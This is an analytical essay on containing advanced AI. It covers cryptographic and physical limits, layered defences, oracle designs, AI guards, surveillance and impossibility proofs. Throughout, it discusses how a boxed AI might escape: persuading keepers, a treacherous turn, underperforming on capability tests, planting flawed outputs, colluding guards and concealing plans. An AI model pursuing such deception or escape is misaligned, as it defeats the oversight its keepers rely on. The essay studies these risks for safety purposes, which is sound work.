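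Alice and Bob trust each other and the AI is an outsider, but in a box the AI is usually one of the parties to the conversation. Informational limits bind every agent, including the AI's human keepers. If the AI shared a random key with a copy of itself outside, the same proof would show that the keepers could not read what the two said to each other, although they could refuse to pass on messages they did not understand.

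### Problems that people only believe to be hard

One-time pads are too cumbersome for most purposes. A bank cannot deliver a fresh supply of random bits to millions of customers, so it uses short keys and relies on the fact that nobody knows how to do the calculations needed to break them quickly. Nobody has proved that no quick method exists. Mathematicians have not even settled whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular cipher is safe, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in the cases that a cipher uses.

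Two events in 2026 showed how AI can upset such beliefs.

One was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes up to 1,024 attempts with ten variables and about 10<sup>30</sup> with a hundred. Much better methods exist, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that the worst-case time for any method would still grow exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the hypothesis.

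The refutation has no direct practical use so far. Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every choice only when there are more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the result neither shows that P equals NP nor provides a shortcut for every difficult problem. But theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this task takes exponential time" no longer show that the task takes exponential time, so a safeguard that relied on such a theorem would need a new justification.

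Ordinary ciphers depend on more specific assumptions. RSA, a widely used encryption method, would fail if attackers could factor large numbers quickly. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor in less than exponential time, and engineers have responded by using longer keys. So a better algorithm does not automatically defeat a cipher. Its speed at the key lengths people use matters more than whether its running time is exponential.

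The other event, a series of discoveries about cryptography itself, bears more directly on containment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model. The first significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum standard for proving who wrote a message. The model did that work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The second improved an existing attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, shortened from the usual ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Neither attack affected a system in use.

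In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, a statement by three federal bodies had found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency's own notice had called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) pointed out.

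*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how far the damage extends. The secrecy matters because some attacks are harder than others to check independently. *some notes about anthropics new results (2026)*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, and see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only speeds up the work, like the one on AES, may need experts to check it even when it comes with a computer-checked proof, because they must confirm that it proves the right statement.

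For Vermeer and Heitzenrater, these discoveries weaken the safeguards that rest on computational difficulty. According to the joint statement, the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics. People relying on that mathematics to contain an AI would have had no warning, and an AI that found the flaws first could have kept them secret. The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, use different mathematics, and the companies reported that the findings do not affect those standards. But HAWK was also a post-quantum design, and its problems in July are a reason not to treat this layer of protection as permanent.

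The one-time pad remains secure because its proof makes no assumption about which calculations are hard. The limits on energy and physical work also still hold.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), saw a possible benefit in the July results. He called this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is choosing new ones and those that survive will deserve more confidence. He made exceptions for the case in which AI breaks all the hard problems and for the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which people who already share a secret key can communicate safely but strangers cannot create one over an open line. Minicrypt would be disastrous for online shopping but much less so for containment, because the people guarding a box can exchange keys in person.

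### How much faster intelligence makes an AI

Cryptography can keep an AI from learning a secret or forging an approval, but this does not explain why a highly intelligent AI with an internet connection could not invent a weapon. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, addresses this question in a paper that treats intelligence as only one of the things an agent needs.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, writes an agent's impact as

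impact = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*,

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each is a score from 0 to 1. The first term covers discoveries, the second covers following known recipes, and the third covers what an agent can do simply because it holds the levers. A dictator of ordinary ability can cause enormous harm through the third alone.

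An agent with *I* = 0.5, *K* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.1 has an impact of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.13. Doubling its intelligence raises this to 0.14, while doubling its control raises it to 0.26. An agent with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. These results follow from how Luuk built the formula, which he offers as an accounting device, not an empirically measured law. The formula also leaves out the pessimists' main worry, that an intelligent agent would use its intelligence to get more knowledge and control.

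Luuk therefore asks how quickly it could do so. An AI with all human knowledge may still need a fact nobody has discovered, and then it has to run tests. He gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have found relativity, because the observations and mathematics it required did not yet exist. Reasoning can suggest the answer long before anyone confirms it, as with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

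In Luuk's model, intelligence is skill at choosing which hypothesis to test. An agent with skill *s* picks the best available hypothesis with probability *s*, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are productive, each test has a chance of *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of being useful. For a superintelligence with skill 0.9 and an ordinary agent with skill 0.1, the speed-up from intelligence is therefore

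(0.9 + 0.1*r*) / (0.1 + 0.9*r*).

The speed-up is about 1.7 if half of all hypotheses are productive, and about 6.2 if one in twenty is. As productive hypotheses become rarer, it approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two agents' skills. The ordinary agent does almost as well on an easy problem. On a hard one, the superintelligence wastes fewer tests but still has to carry out the useful ones.

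Physical tests take time no matter how intelligent the agent planning them is, and this limit is called the experimental bottleneck. In drug development, making a new compound takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Running many tests in parallel helps with some problems, but it helps less when each test depends on the result of the one before.

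Luuk simulated the process with agents that had to find a set of useful discoveries among many false leads, where some discoveries became available only after others. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. Some versions also contained ten authorisation steps, which stood for measures such as a second person's approval or a compulsory wait. These steps took 20 times as long as a normal test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case. The average times to finish were:

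| Scenario | Ordinary agent (skill 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (skill 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The authorisation steps delayed the superintelligent digital agent by about 41 units of time and the ordinary one by about 56. This made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the ordinary one only about 1.6 times slower, because the superintelligent agent wasted so little time to begin with. In the physical case, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

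The falling speed-ups are less reassuring than they look. Even with all the authorisation steps in place, the superintelligent agent in the digital scenario finishes sooner than the ordinary agent does without them. The ceiling of 9 also depends on Luuk's choice to give the ordinary agent a skill of 0.1. If human scientists have a skill of 0.001 on this scale, the same superintelligence could be up to 900 times faster. When Luuk compared the superintelligence with an almost random agent, it was 77 times faster in the digital scenario and 18 times faster once he added the authorisation steps, so the fall in the speed-up is more trustworthy than any particular figure.

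The model also assumes that no amount of intelligence can shorten a test, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. He argues that building and checking a better instrument would itself take time, but accepts that later tests could then be much faster, which his simulation leaves out. Automated laboratories might also shorten some tests.

Another assumption, that nobody can bypass the authorisation steps, matters even more for containment. An AI in the simulation cannot forge an approval or talk an official into giving one. The results therefore show how useful such steps would be if they held, but provide no evidence that they would. Luuk concedes that restricting control is futile in the end if every complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls and a superintelligence will always find it. He denies that superintelligence alone makes restriction futile, since the AI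 must also get the information and access it needs to exploit the flaw, and finish before anyone responds.

Luuk is most worried about purely digital attacks, where tests can take seconds and an AI can act as soon as it gains control. The work on HAWK fits this exception well, because the model could check its ideas without a laboratory. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring several people or a physical key for the most dangerous digital commands. He expects commercial pressure to weaken such measures because they are slow.

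### Safeguards that have already failed

The commentary that pointed to Stuxnet makes similar complaints about other safeguards named in the RAND report. It argues that an AI can defeat Faraday cages and cryptography by manipulating people, and that limits on data transfer may not help if the AI needs to send very little.

These complaints are valid for complete systems, but they do not refute the physical and informational limits those systems rely on. Opening the door of a Faraday cage defeats it without changing how metal blocks radio waves, and handing over the key to a one-time pad exposes the message without invalidating the proof that the cipher is secure. But owners want their secrets kept, so for them the person holding the key is as much a part of the system as the cipher.

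Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider this weakness. They call humans side channels, meaning routes by which an attacker can get around a protocol without breaking it. They answer that persuasion may fail and may expose the AI, and that no single person should be able to grant access. The mathematics of the one-time pad provides a way to split a key between two people. Suppose the key is 0110. One official receives four random bits, say 1100, and a second receives 1010. Writing 1 where the two strings differ and 0 where they match gives 0110, but either string alone is compatible with all 16 possible keys. An AI that persuades the first official to share a string learns nothing about the key and still has to approach the second, who may report it.

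Needing a string from each of two officials makes the AI's task harder, but nobody can calculate in advance by how much. If each official had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the AI would get both strings 1% of the time. If the same argument works on both, the second official adds very little protection. The commentary describes this as the stronger part of the report, but leaves open whether the AI's chance of success can be made as small as Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope.

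It also argues that defenders probably couldn't protect enough of the world. Nuclear weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars would all need protection, and defenders might have to reassess each one as AI improved. Luuk's approach would reduce this work by focusing on the few most important controls, but someone would have to identify them correctly, and a new invention could require more.

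Upgrading encryption also takes time. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments set deadlines running to 2035 for the change (Parekh, 2026, *AI: AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). When their models found the weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own changeover up from several years away to the first half of 2027 and restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

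RAND can respond to the problem of slow upgrades by advising that the tools be prepared long before a crisis. The change in cryptography supports that advice, because the companies could switch quickly only to a replacement that already existed. But it also supports the critics, because two leading AI companies with strong reasons to move fast and a finished standard to adopt still expected to need months. An AI that went from harmless to dangerous in a few weeks would not give them that long.

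## The view that containment can only buy time

Some writers accept most of the case against containing a superintelligence but still want to contain AIs of limited ability for short periods, while people work on a lasting solution. They care most about how long a container will probably hold and what its keepers can achieve in the meantime.

### An AI that only answers questions

The best-known design for such a period is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University examined it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this narrow approach poses considerable challenges.

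Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why. A very intelligent oracle could persuade someone to release it by offering a world without poverty or disease, or it could supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. This last route requires no deception, and an oracle that has given honest and useful answers for years would be more likely to become indispensable than a bad one.

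The companion paper gives two main reasons to build the box anyway. One is that simple physical barriers rule out whole classes of escape. An AI might hack an advanced electronic lock using a blinking light, but without limbs it cannot break through a wall. An AI with access to a factory could escape in many ways, while an oracle without one has to work through people.

The other reason is that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an independent AI their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The companion paper suggests that a safe independent AI may be many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, because human values take so much detail to describe.

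This argument is convincing for questions of fact. It is less convincing when somebody asks an oracle what to do, because a useful reply has to select a few true facts from millions, and the selection depends on what the oracle treats as important. The argument also concerns only the oracle's own behaviour, so it does not address how a tyrant might use accurate answers from a perfectly safe oracle.

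### Layers of defence

In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), Alexey Turchin collected several dozen ideas for containing an AI and arranged them in four layers, modelled on the safety systems of a nuclear power station.

| Layer | In a nuclear power station | Around an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel and reactor physics that limit a runaway reaction | A design that limits the AI's goals and its ability to improve itself |
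| Detection and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency control rods | Monitoring that stops the AI when it turns against its keepers |
| Barriers | A concrete containment building | Isolation from the outside world |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Attempts to stop an AI that has escaped |

Turchin places most of his hope in the second layer, which is meant to catch the AI's "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative begins to act against its owners. An AI cannot hide its plans before it has decided to hide them, so anyone able to read its reasoning might see that decision, though it could be visible for as little as a millisecond. If the AI gets past this layer, Turchin gives the isolation around it perhaps a 10% chance of stopping it. The last layer is weaker than its nuclear counterpart, because radioactive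 contamination thins out with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI may gain resources.

The argument for using many weak layers is that they are unlikely to all fail at once. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Even thirty independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042).

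That 4% is for a single escape attempt, and repeated attempts would raise it. The measures may also share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI finds one trick that defeats all thirty, such as winning over the person who runs them. The risk for a single attempt rises from about 4% to about 14%, and adding another hundred measures could not bring it below 10%. Turchin acknowledges a similar objection from Yudkowsky, that a sufficiently capable agent may get through every stage or bypass them all.

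The nuclear comparison also makes containment look more promising than it should. Much of a reactor's safety comes from its fuel, which is too dilute to explode like a bomb. Nobody knows of a similar physical limit that would stop an AI from improving. Unlike a reactor, an AI could also look for gaps in its own safety systems.

### A safe level and a limited number of runs

Turchin proposes keeping an AI at a level where it is useful but not capable enough to break its container from the inside, much as the operators of a nuclear power station keep the chain reaction steady so that the station doesn't have to withstand an unlimited one. He puts the safe level at roughly the ability of ten people working together, which is about as many as one manager can usually control. He expects a system equal to more than a thousand people to defeat most of the defences on his list. Both figures are guesses,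 and he calls the first intuitive.

Turchin also argues that a box could keep an AI below the threshold. To become more capable in secret, an AI needs a method that it can already invent and that its keepers will not notice. The most effective methods tend to be easy to notice. For example, an AI that built a full model of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power.

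No instrument measures an AI's intelligence the way a reactor's instruments measure the level of its reaction. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith points out that an AI might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. He also expects AI abilities to be uneven. A system that matched ten people on average might be far better than any human at finding software flaws, the ability that matters most for containment.

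Turchin also proposes using a powerful AI only rarely. A self-driving car makes decisions continuously, and he estimates that it should make fewer than one fatal mistake in about three billion seconds of driving. People could accept a much higher error rate from an oracle they consult only on very hard problems. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. It falls to 37% after 10,000 uses and to less than one in 20,000 after 100,000.

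A 10% chance of catastrophe is still enormous. The example also assumes that the keepers know the risk per use, which they would have to measure. The companion paper on oracles suggests asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, then checking a random sample of the answers. If the keepers check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 answers with no errors, far more than the 1,000 uses they wanted to make. Such a test also cannot rule out a single deliberate lie later, when lying would help the AI to get out.

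Turchin suggests getting more from each use of an oracle. People could ask it once for a simpler program that searches for drugs, and then run that program as often as they like, instead of asking for one drug after another. They would consult the oracle less often, but the program is itself a long message from the oracle, and running it gives the oracle's work a much more direct effect than reading a sentence would. The number of uses is therefore a fair measure of risk only if the uses are of a similar kind.

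### Why a useful AI is hard to isolate

An AI's answer can help or hurt people only if someone acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is the extreme case of this trade-off, but every milder form of containment involves it too.

The companion paper considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A single reply conveys very little, but twenty replies can form 3<sup>20</sup> different sequences, or about 3.5 billion. With twenty well-chosen questions, the keepers could therefore pick the most promising drug from a list of 3.5 billion candidates. A dishonest oracle can use the same replies to lead them to whichever candidate it prefers. Allowing only ten replies cuts the number of sequences to 59,049, which makes the oracle less dangerous and less helpful by the same factor.

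The keepers have an advantage in this exchange because they write the list. If every drug on it is harmless, the oracle cannot do harm by choosing among them. The keepers can also test its choice before anyone relies on it, as Alice could check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. So an answer can be useful without being equally dangerous if people can limit its possible consequences in advance or check it independently. They lose both safeguards when they want something they could neither have listed nor understood.

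Turchin thinks a very well isolated AI would be rather useless, fit only for abstract mathematics. Such an AI may be more useful than he supposed in 2021, since mathematical answers are often checkable and some are valuable. But the weaknesses that AI models found in HAWK and other cryptography show that a mathematical result can be harmful even when people can fully verify it.

There is always pressure to use an oracle more, because each task it performs well makes the next permission easier to defend. Each permission also gives the AI another way to affect the world. Turchin adds that a container might encourage people to take greater risks, much as he believes motorcyclists ride faster when they wear helmets. He expects a complete container to need hundreds or thousands of people and billions of dollars, and he doubts that competing developers would have the time or money to build one.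 Competition favours less restricted AIs, as Vinge argued, so the time gained by boxing an AI depends on what every other developer is doing.

### Earlier AIs as guards

AI guards could solve part of the problem because they could be fast and numerous, unlike the masters of Vinge's prisoner. If human guards have time to check only one action in a thousand and an AI needs just five actions to do serious harm, there is a 99.5% chance that they check none of the five. AI guards might be cheap enough to check every action before it takes effect. Carlsmith therefore considers the shortage and slowness of oversight less fundamental problems, which people can largely overcome by spending enough on computing.

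The guards must also recognise a dangerous action when they see one. Carlsmith's central worry, which resembles Arbital's strong uncontainability, is that humans might neither foresee an advanced AI's strategy nor recognise it as harmful. Recognising such a strategy should be easier than foreseeing it, because a guard can examine what the AI is doing, whereas the designer of a box has to close every opening beforehand. Carlsmith still concludes that people would need help of superhuman quality to contain a superintelligence reliably.

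Another claim is that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. Carlsmith has called this worryingly plausible, though not obviously true. If it is true, using AIs as guards creates a new danger, because any group of guards strong enough to contain a superintelligence could also overpower everybody else if they joined it. People would then have to ensure that several superintelligences never cooperate, which may be no easier than containing one.

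The alternative is to use many weaker guards. Enough people of ordinary ability, given enough time, can often do what one slightly more capable person can. If the same holds at every level of ability, then perhaps enough humans, or enough human-level AIs, could match a superintelligence.

A reader's comment on Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem* identifies a gap in this reasoning with an analogy to children lifting weights. Enough four-year-olds can lift whatever one five-year-old can. But to continue the chain to older children, they would have to match a whole team of five-year-olds, and some teams of five-year-olds could lift more than any number of four-year-olds. This could happen if only a few children fit around the weight at once. Thinking may have similar bottlenecks, since some ideas can't be divided among several minds. The comment shows that having many weak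 guards does not guarantee success, though they might still succeed.

But guards can inspect the AI's work while it cannot inspect theirs, and they may be able to stop it after one mistake, so they might succeed even if they are somewhat less intelligent than the AI they watch. People could check the first generation of AI guards, which could check a slightly more capable generation, and so on. Carlsmith considers this kind of bootstrapping one of the more promising ways forward, starting with AIs near human level that cannot overpower humanity but can greatly improve its defences. However, the risk of failure grows with each generation added. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is only about 60%.

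A guard can fail because it does not understand what it sees or does not want to report it. Carlsmith distinguishes between trusted help, from humans and AIs too weak to be plotting against their owners, and untrusted help, from AIs that might be. An untrusted guard could approve a harmful action or fail to report a weakness in the box. The companion paper suggests that several different oracles, unable to communicate, would be unlikely to invent the same lie. This is reasonable when there are many possible lies and the oracles want different things, but less reassuring when the guards are copies of the AI they watch, since copies might reach the same decision without communicating.

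People could try to prevent such cooperation, but Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted guards against a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game". A superintelligence might be able to collude in ways that nobody would recognise. To detect this collusion, people would need the trusted superhuman help that they already lacked.

AI guards also make containment less attractive, because its safety then depends on the guards' own goals. This may still be progress, because people can probably judge a weak AI's goals more easily than a superintelligence's. But this dependence explains why Carlsmith sees restrictions as most useful for earlier systems. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of shaping AIs' goals by the time they build a full superintelligence.

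### Whether a later AI is easier to contain

As Buterin argued, a later AI might face monitoring that is already in place. The people containing it might also have practised on weaker systems, fixed some of the faults in their containers and trained trustworthy guards.

But delay would also make the defenders' job harder, because the AI would be more capable and better methods and hardware would let more people build one like it. Turchin thinks containment may work for the first human-level AI but will eventually fail if millions of AIs run for many years. If each of a million boxes had a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, about 100 would fail every year, and the defenders would have to find and stop every dangerous AI that escaped.

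The gap between the AI and its most capable trusted guards matters more than the date. If it takes two years to establish trust in a new model, the guards will be only a little behind when models improve slowly, but could be hopelessly outmatched when models improve quickly. Delay therefore helps most when people slow the development of more capable AIs while they work on guards and defences, and may not help at all if everything advances at its usual speed.

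### Supervision before a superintelligence exists

If the gap matters most, external supervision may be safest to use before anyone has built a superintelligence. Turchin reaches this conclusion about his own layers, which he thinks could help keep a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent but could not help contain it once it had.

Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and use monitoring to stop the research that leads to superintelligence. But in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that monitoring could not hold forever, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AIs or somebody would evade the ban. They suspect that keeping humanity at its present level permanently would take draconian control over what people think and do. Even without such control, they would not want humanity to stay at that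 level, because they hope its descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

They therefore want a pause of several decades. Their preferred plan is to use biotechnology to make some future researchers much more intelligent than anyone alive today, in the hope that these researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. Scientists would first have to develop the technique, and the children born with enhanced intelligence would then need about twenty years to grow up and train, so a pause of five or ten years would achieve little. Carlsmith's plan, which relies on help from AIs near human level, could move much faster, but it requires people to build and run some of the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid.

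Carlsmith's plan requires boxes that hold moderately capable AIs while they do useful work. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan instead requires supervision that finds a forbidden project before it succeeds. The supervisors would then be up against human researchers and their companies or governments, not a superintelligence, but a single undetected project could make the whole effort fail.

Turchin describes much broader supervision, which he calls an "inverse containment system". It would treat the whole outside world as a box and watch computer networks for unusual activity. He argues that the monitoring would have to reach everywhere, because somebody could build a dangerous AI in a secret location.

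A superintelligence could do this monitoring, but then people would have to control it. Turchin instead proposes using narrow AI, systems that are very good at particular tasks, such as finding patterns in large collections of data, but lack general intelligence. They would help a kind of police force identify laboratories and individuals doing forbidden research. The advantage is that these systems are too weak to need containing themselves. They may also be too weak to detect an unfamiliar method of building AI, although they would only have to outwit the human builders.

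Turchin describes how such a police force might come about, but he does not recommend this route. An intelligence agency in a nuclear-armed state would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, take control of the world and then set up the surveillance. He warns that a state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and that a successful one could become a corrupt global dictatorship. He would prefer countries to create a joint body peacefully, but thinks this is unlikely. He argues that even that body would need surveillance to do its job.

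### Liberty

Bostrom has made a general case for surveillance of this kind. As Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a world in which technology eventually makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing it. Each state would need to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and all would need a reliable way to cooperate. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, "freedom officers" monitor everybody through a "freedom tag" that each person wears.

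Whoever runs such a system can use it against journalists, political opponents or anyone else. The secret police of the twentieth century did great harm with much cruder tools, though they were partly limited by needing large numbers of people willing to do the watching. AI guards would remove that limit. Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's solution and suspects that there are others.

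But he also wonders whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German Stasi knew about most citizens, yet he has seen much less abuse than he would have predicted in 2000. He suggests looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it will detect catastrophic threats without infringing other freedoms. Past systems had little outside oversight and rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, so there may be much room for improvement.

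His example of Apple only weakly supports this hope, because Apple cannot arrest its customers and they can buy another phone. A system that could stop a hidden AI project anywhere would need powers of search and force, and nobody could opt out. Nielsen observes that surveillance tends towards monopoly more than computation does, which makes it easier to run effectively but leaves people without an alternative if the operator abuses it.

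Yudkowsky and Soares reply instead that superintelligence can be prevented without watching everyone. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they point out that building a leading AI currently takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a few large facilities and the supply of chips, as they would under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. For most people, this need be no more intrusive than the controls on nuclear weapons technology. The ban would also apply to governments, so no state could forbid its citizens to build a superintelligence and then build one itself.

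This answers the objection well for as long as dangerous AI needs huge facilities. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods and hardware halve that number every year. After ten years it would need about 100 chips, and after seventeen it would need only one. Inspectors who began by checking a few buildings would eventually have to search homes.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if progress continues, but they reply that people can choose to restrict further improvements in chips and research into AI methods. Such restrictions would keep physical inspections narrow, but they would extend the controls to ideas. A government can count chips without reading anybody's notes, but a ban on better algorithms would cover work that a few people could do with a whiteboard.

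## What can be proved about a box

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can correctly predict, for every possible AI program, whether it will harm people. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved that software placed around an AI can block every action on a forbidden list, however intelligent the AI is. Both proofs are correct, although they seem to give opposite answers to whether a box could hold a superintelligence. The first is about predicting what an AI will do, and the second is about limiting what it can do.

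### Programs that may never stop

The impossibility proof starts from the fact that some ordinary programs finish and others run forever, and it can be extremely hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every whole number *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Pierre de Fermat wrote around 1637 that no such numbers exist, but nobody published a proof until Andrew Wiles in 1995. The program would run forever, but for more than 350 years nobody could have been sure of that. Running it would not have settled the question, because a program that has run for a billion years might still stop a second later.

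The halting problem is the task of deciding whether any given program will stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. A programmer could then use it to write a second program, called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If Halt reports that the program would stop, Contrary runs forever. Otherwise it stops.

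When Contrary is given its own code as input, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so a perfect Halt cannot exist.

### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues first released their argument in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program, *R*, that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the result. To contain it perfectly, people would need a detector, Harm(*R*, *D*), that determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. A second program, Control, would block *R* if it would cause harm and run it if not.

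The proof that no such detector can exist uses a specially built program called HaltHarm:

1. HaltHarm receives a program *T* and an input *I*. It runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, so this step cannot hurt anyone.
2. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm carries out HarmHumans, an instruction that harms people and takes a limited time.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction and is harmless.
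4. Anyone who wants to know whether *T* stops can apply the harm detector to HaltHarm and read off the answer.
5. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

If *T* is the search for an exception to Fermat's claim, HaltHarm is harmless. But to establish this before 1995, a detector would have had to prove Fermat's claim, which mathematicians had failed to do for centuries.

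Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and has at least one harmful action available. A detector for such a machine would have to work on every program the machine might run, including HaltHarm. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". Rice's theorem, a more general result, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no program can always recognise a superintelligence either.

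### What the impossibility proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people may still be able to settle any particular case. The 2021 article contains an example, the busy beaver, which is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify all busy beavers, and the article mentions about 40 machines with five internal states whose behaviour nobody had determined. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined all of them, with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for more than the record 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains unsolvable, and machines with more states remain harder.

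Keepers could also limit the running time. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but running a program for a billion steps shows whether it stops within that limit. If HaltHarm had only that long to act, a trial run of *T* in isolation would show whether HaltHarm was dangerous. A trial run would reveal less about a real AI, because the keepers would have to imitate the outside world in detail, and an AI that recognised the trial might behave well until it was over.

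A more important gap is that a guard does not have to classify every program correctly, because it can refuse any program that nobody has proved safe. Such a guard would have refused HaltHarm with the Fermat search until 1995. If it accepted only computer-checked proofs, it would have refused the program until September 2026, when the AI model Claude completed the first such proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took Claude 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Blocking a harmless program all that time would have been wasteful but not dangerous.

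A guard can block everything dangerous despite the halting problem, but only by also blocking some things that are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues reach a bleaker result partly because they call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allows it to act. By that standard, the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares buried under a dozen metres of concrete is not contained, because the concrete blocks its harmless actions too.

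The 2021 version adds that detectors could be approximate, but that people would at best have to accept a tiny, nonzero error rate. This is too pessimistic about a guard that approves only programs proved safe, since all of its errors can be refusals. If a guard is only right in most cases, a tiny error rate is too much to expect, because a superintelligence that could choose which program to run would look for one that the guard misjudges.

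The journal version also begins by supposing that people already have a perfect container, in which experts test a superintelligence to decide whether to release it. The theorem therefore most directly rules out an infallible test for deciding whether to release the AI. Yampolskiy, whom the article quotes, thinks nobody should ever release one.

Proving that a superintelligence is harmless would require an exact definition of harm and a model of how the whole world would respond to the AI. Nobody can write either, so in practice a guard who demanded such a proof would refuse every time. This problem has little to do with the limits Turing proved. A box is more useful if its guard can ignore the AI's plans and concentrate on a short list of things the AI is able to do.

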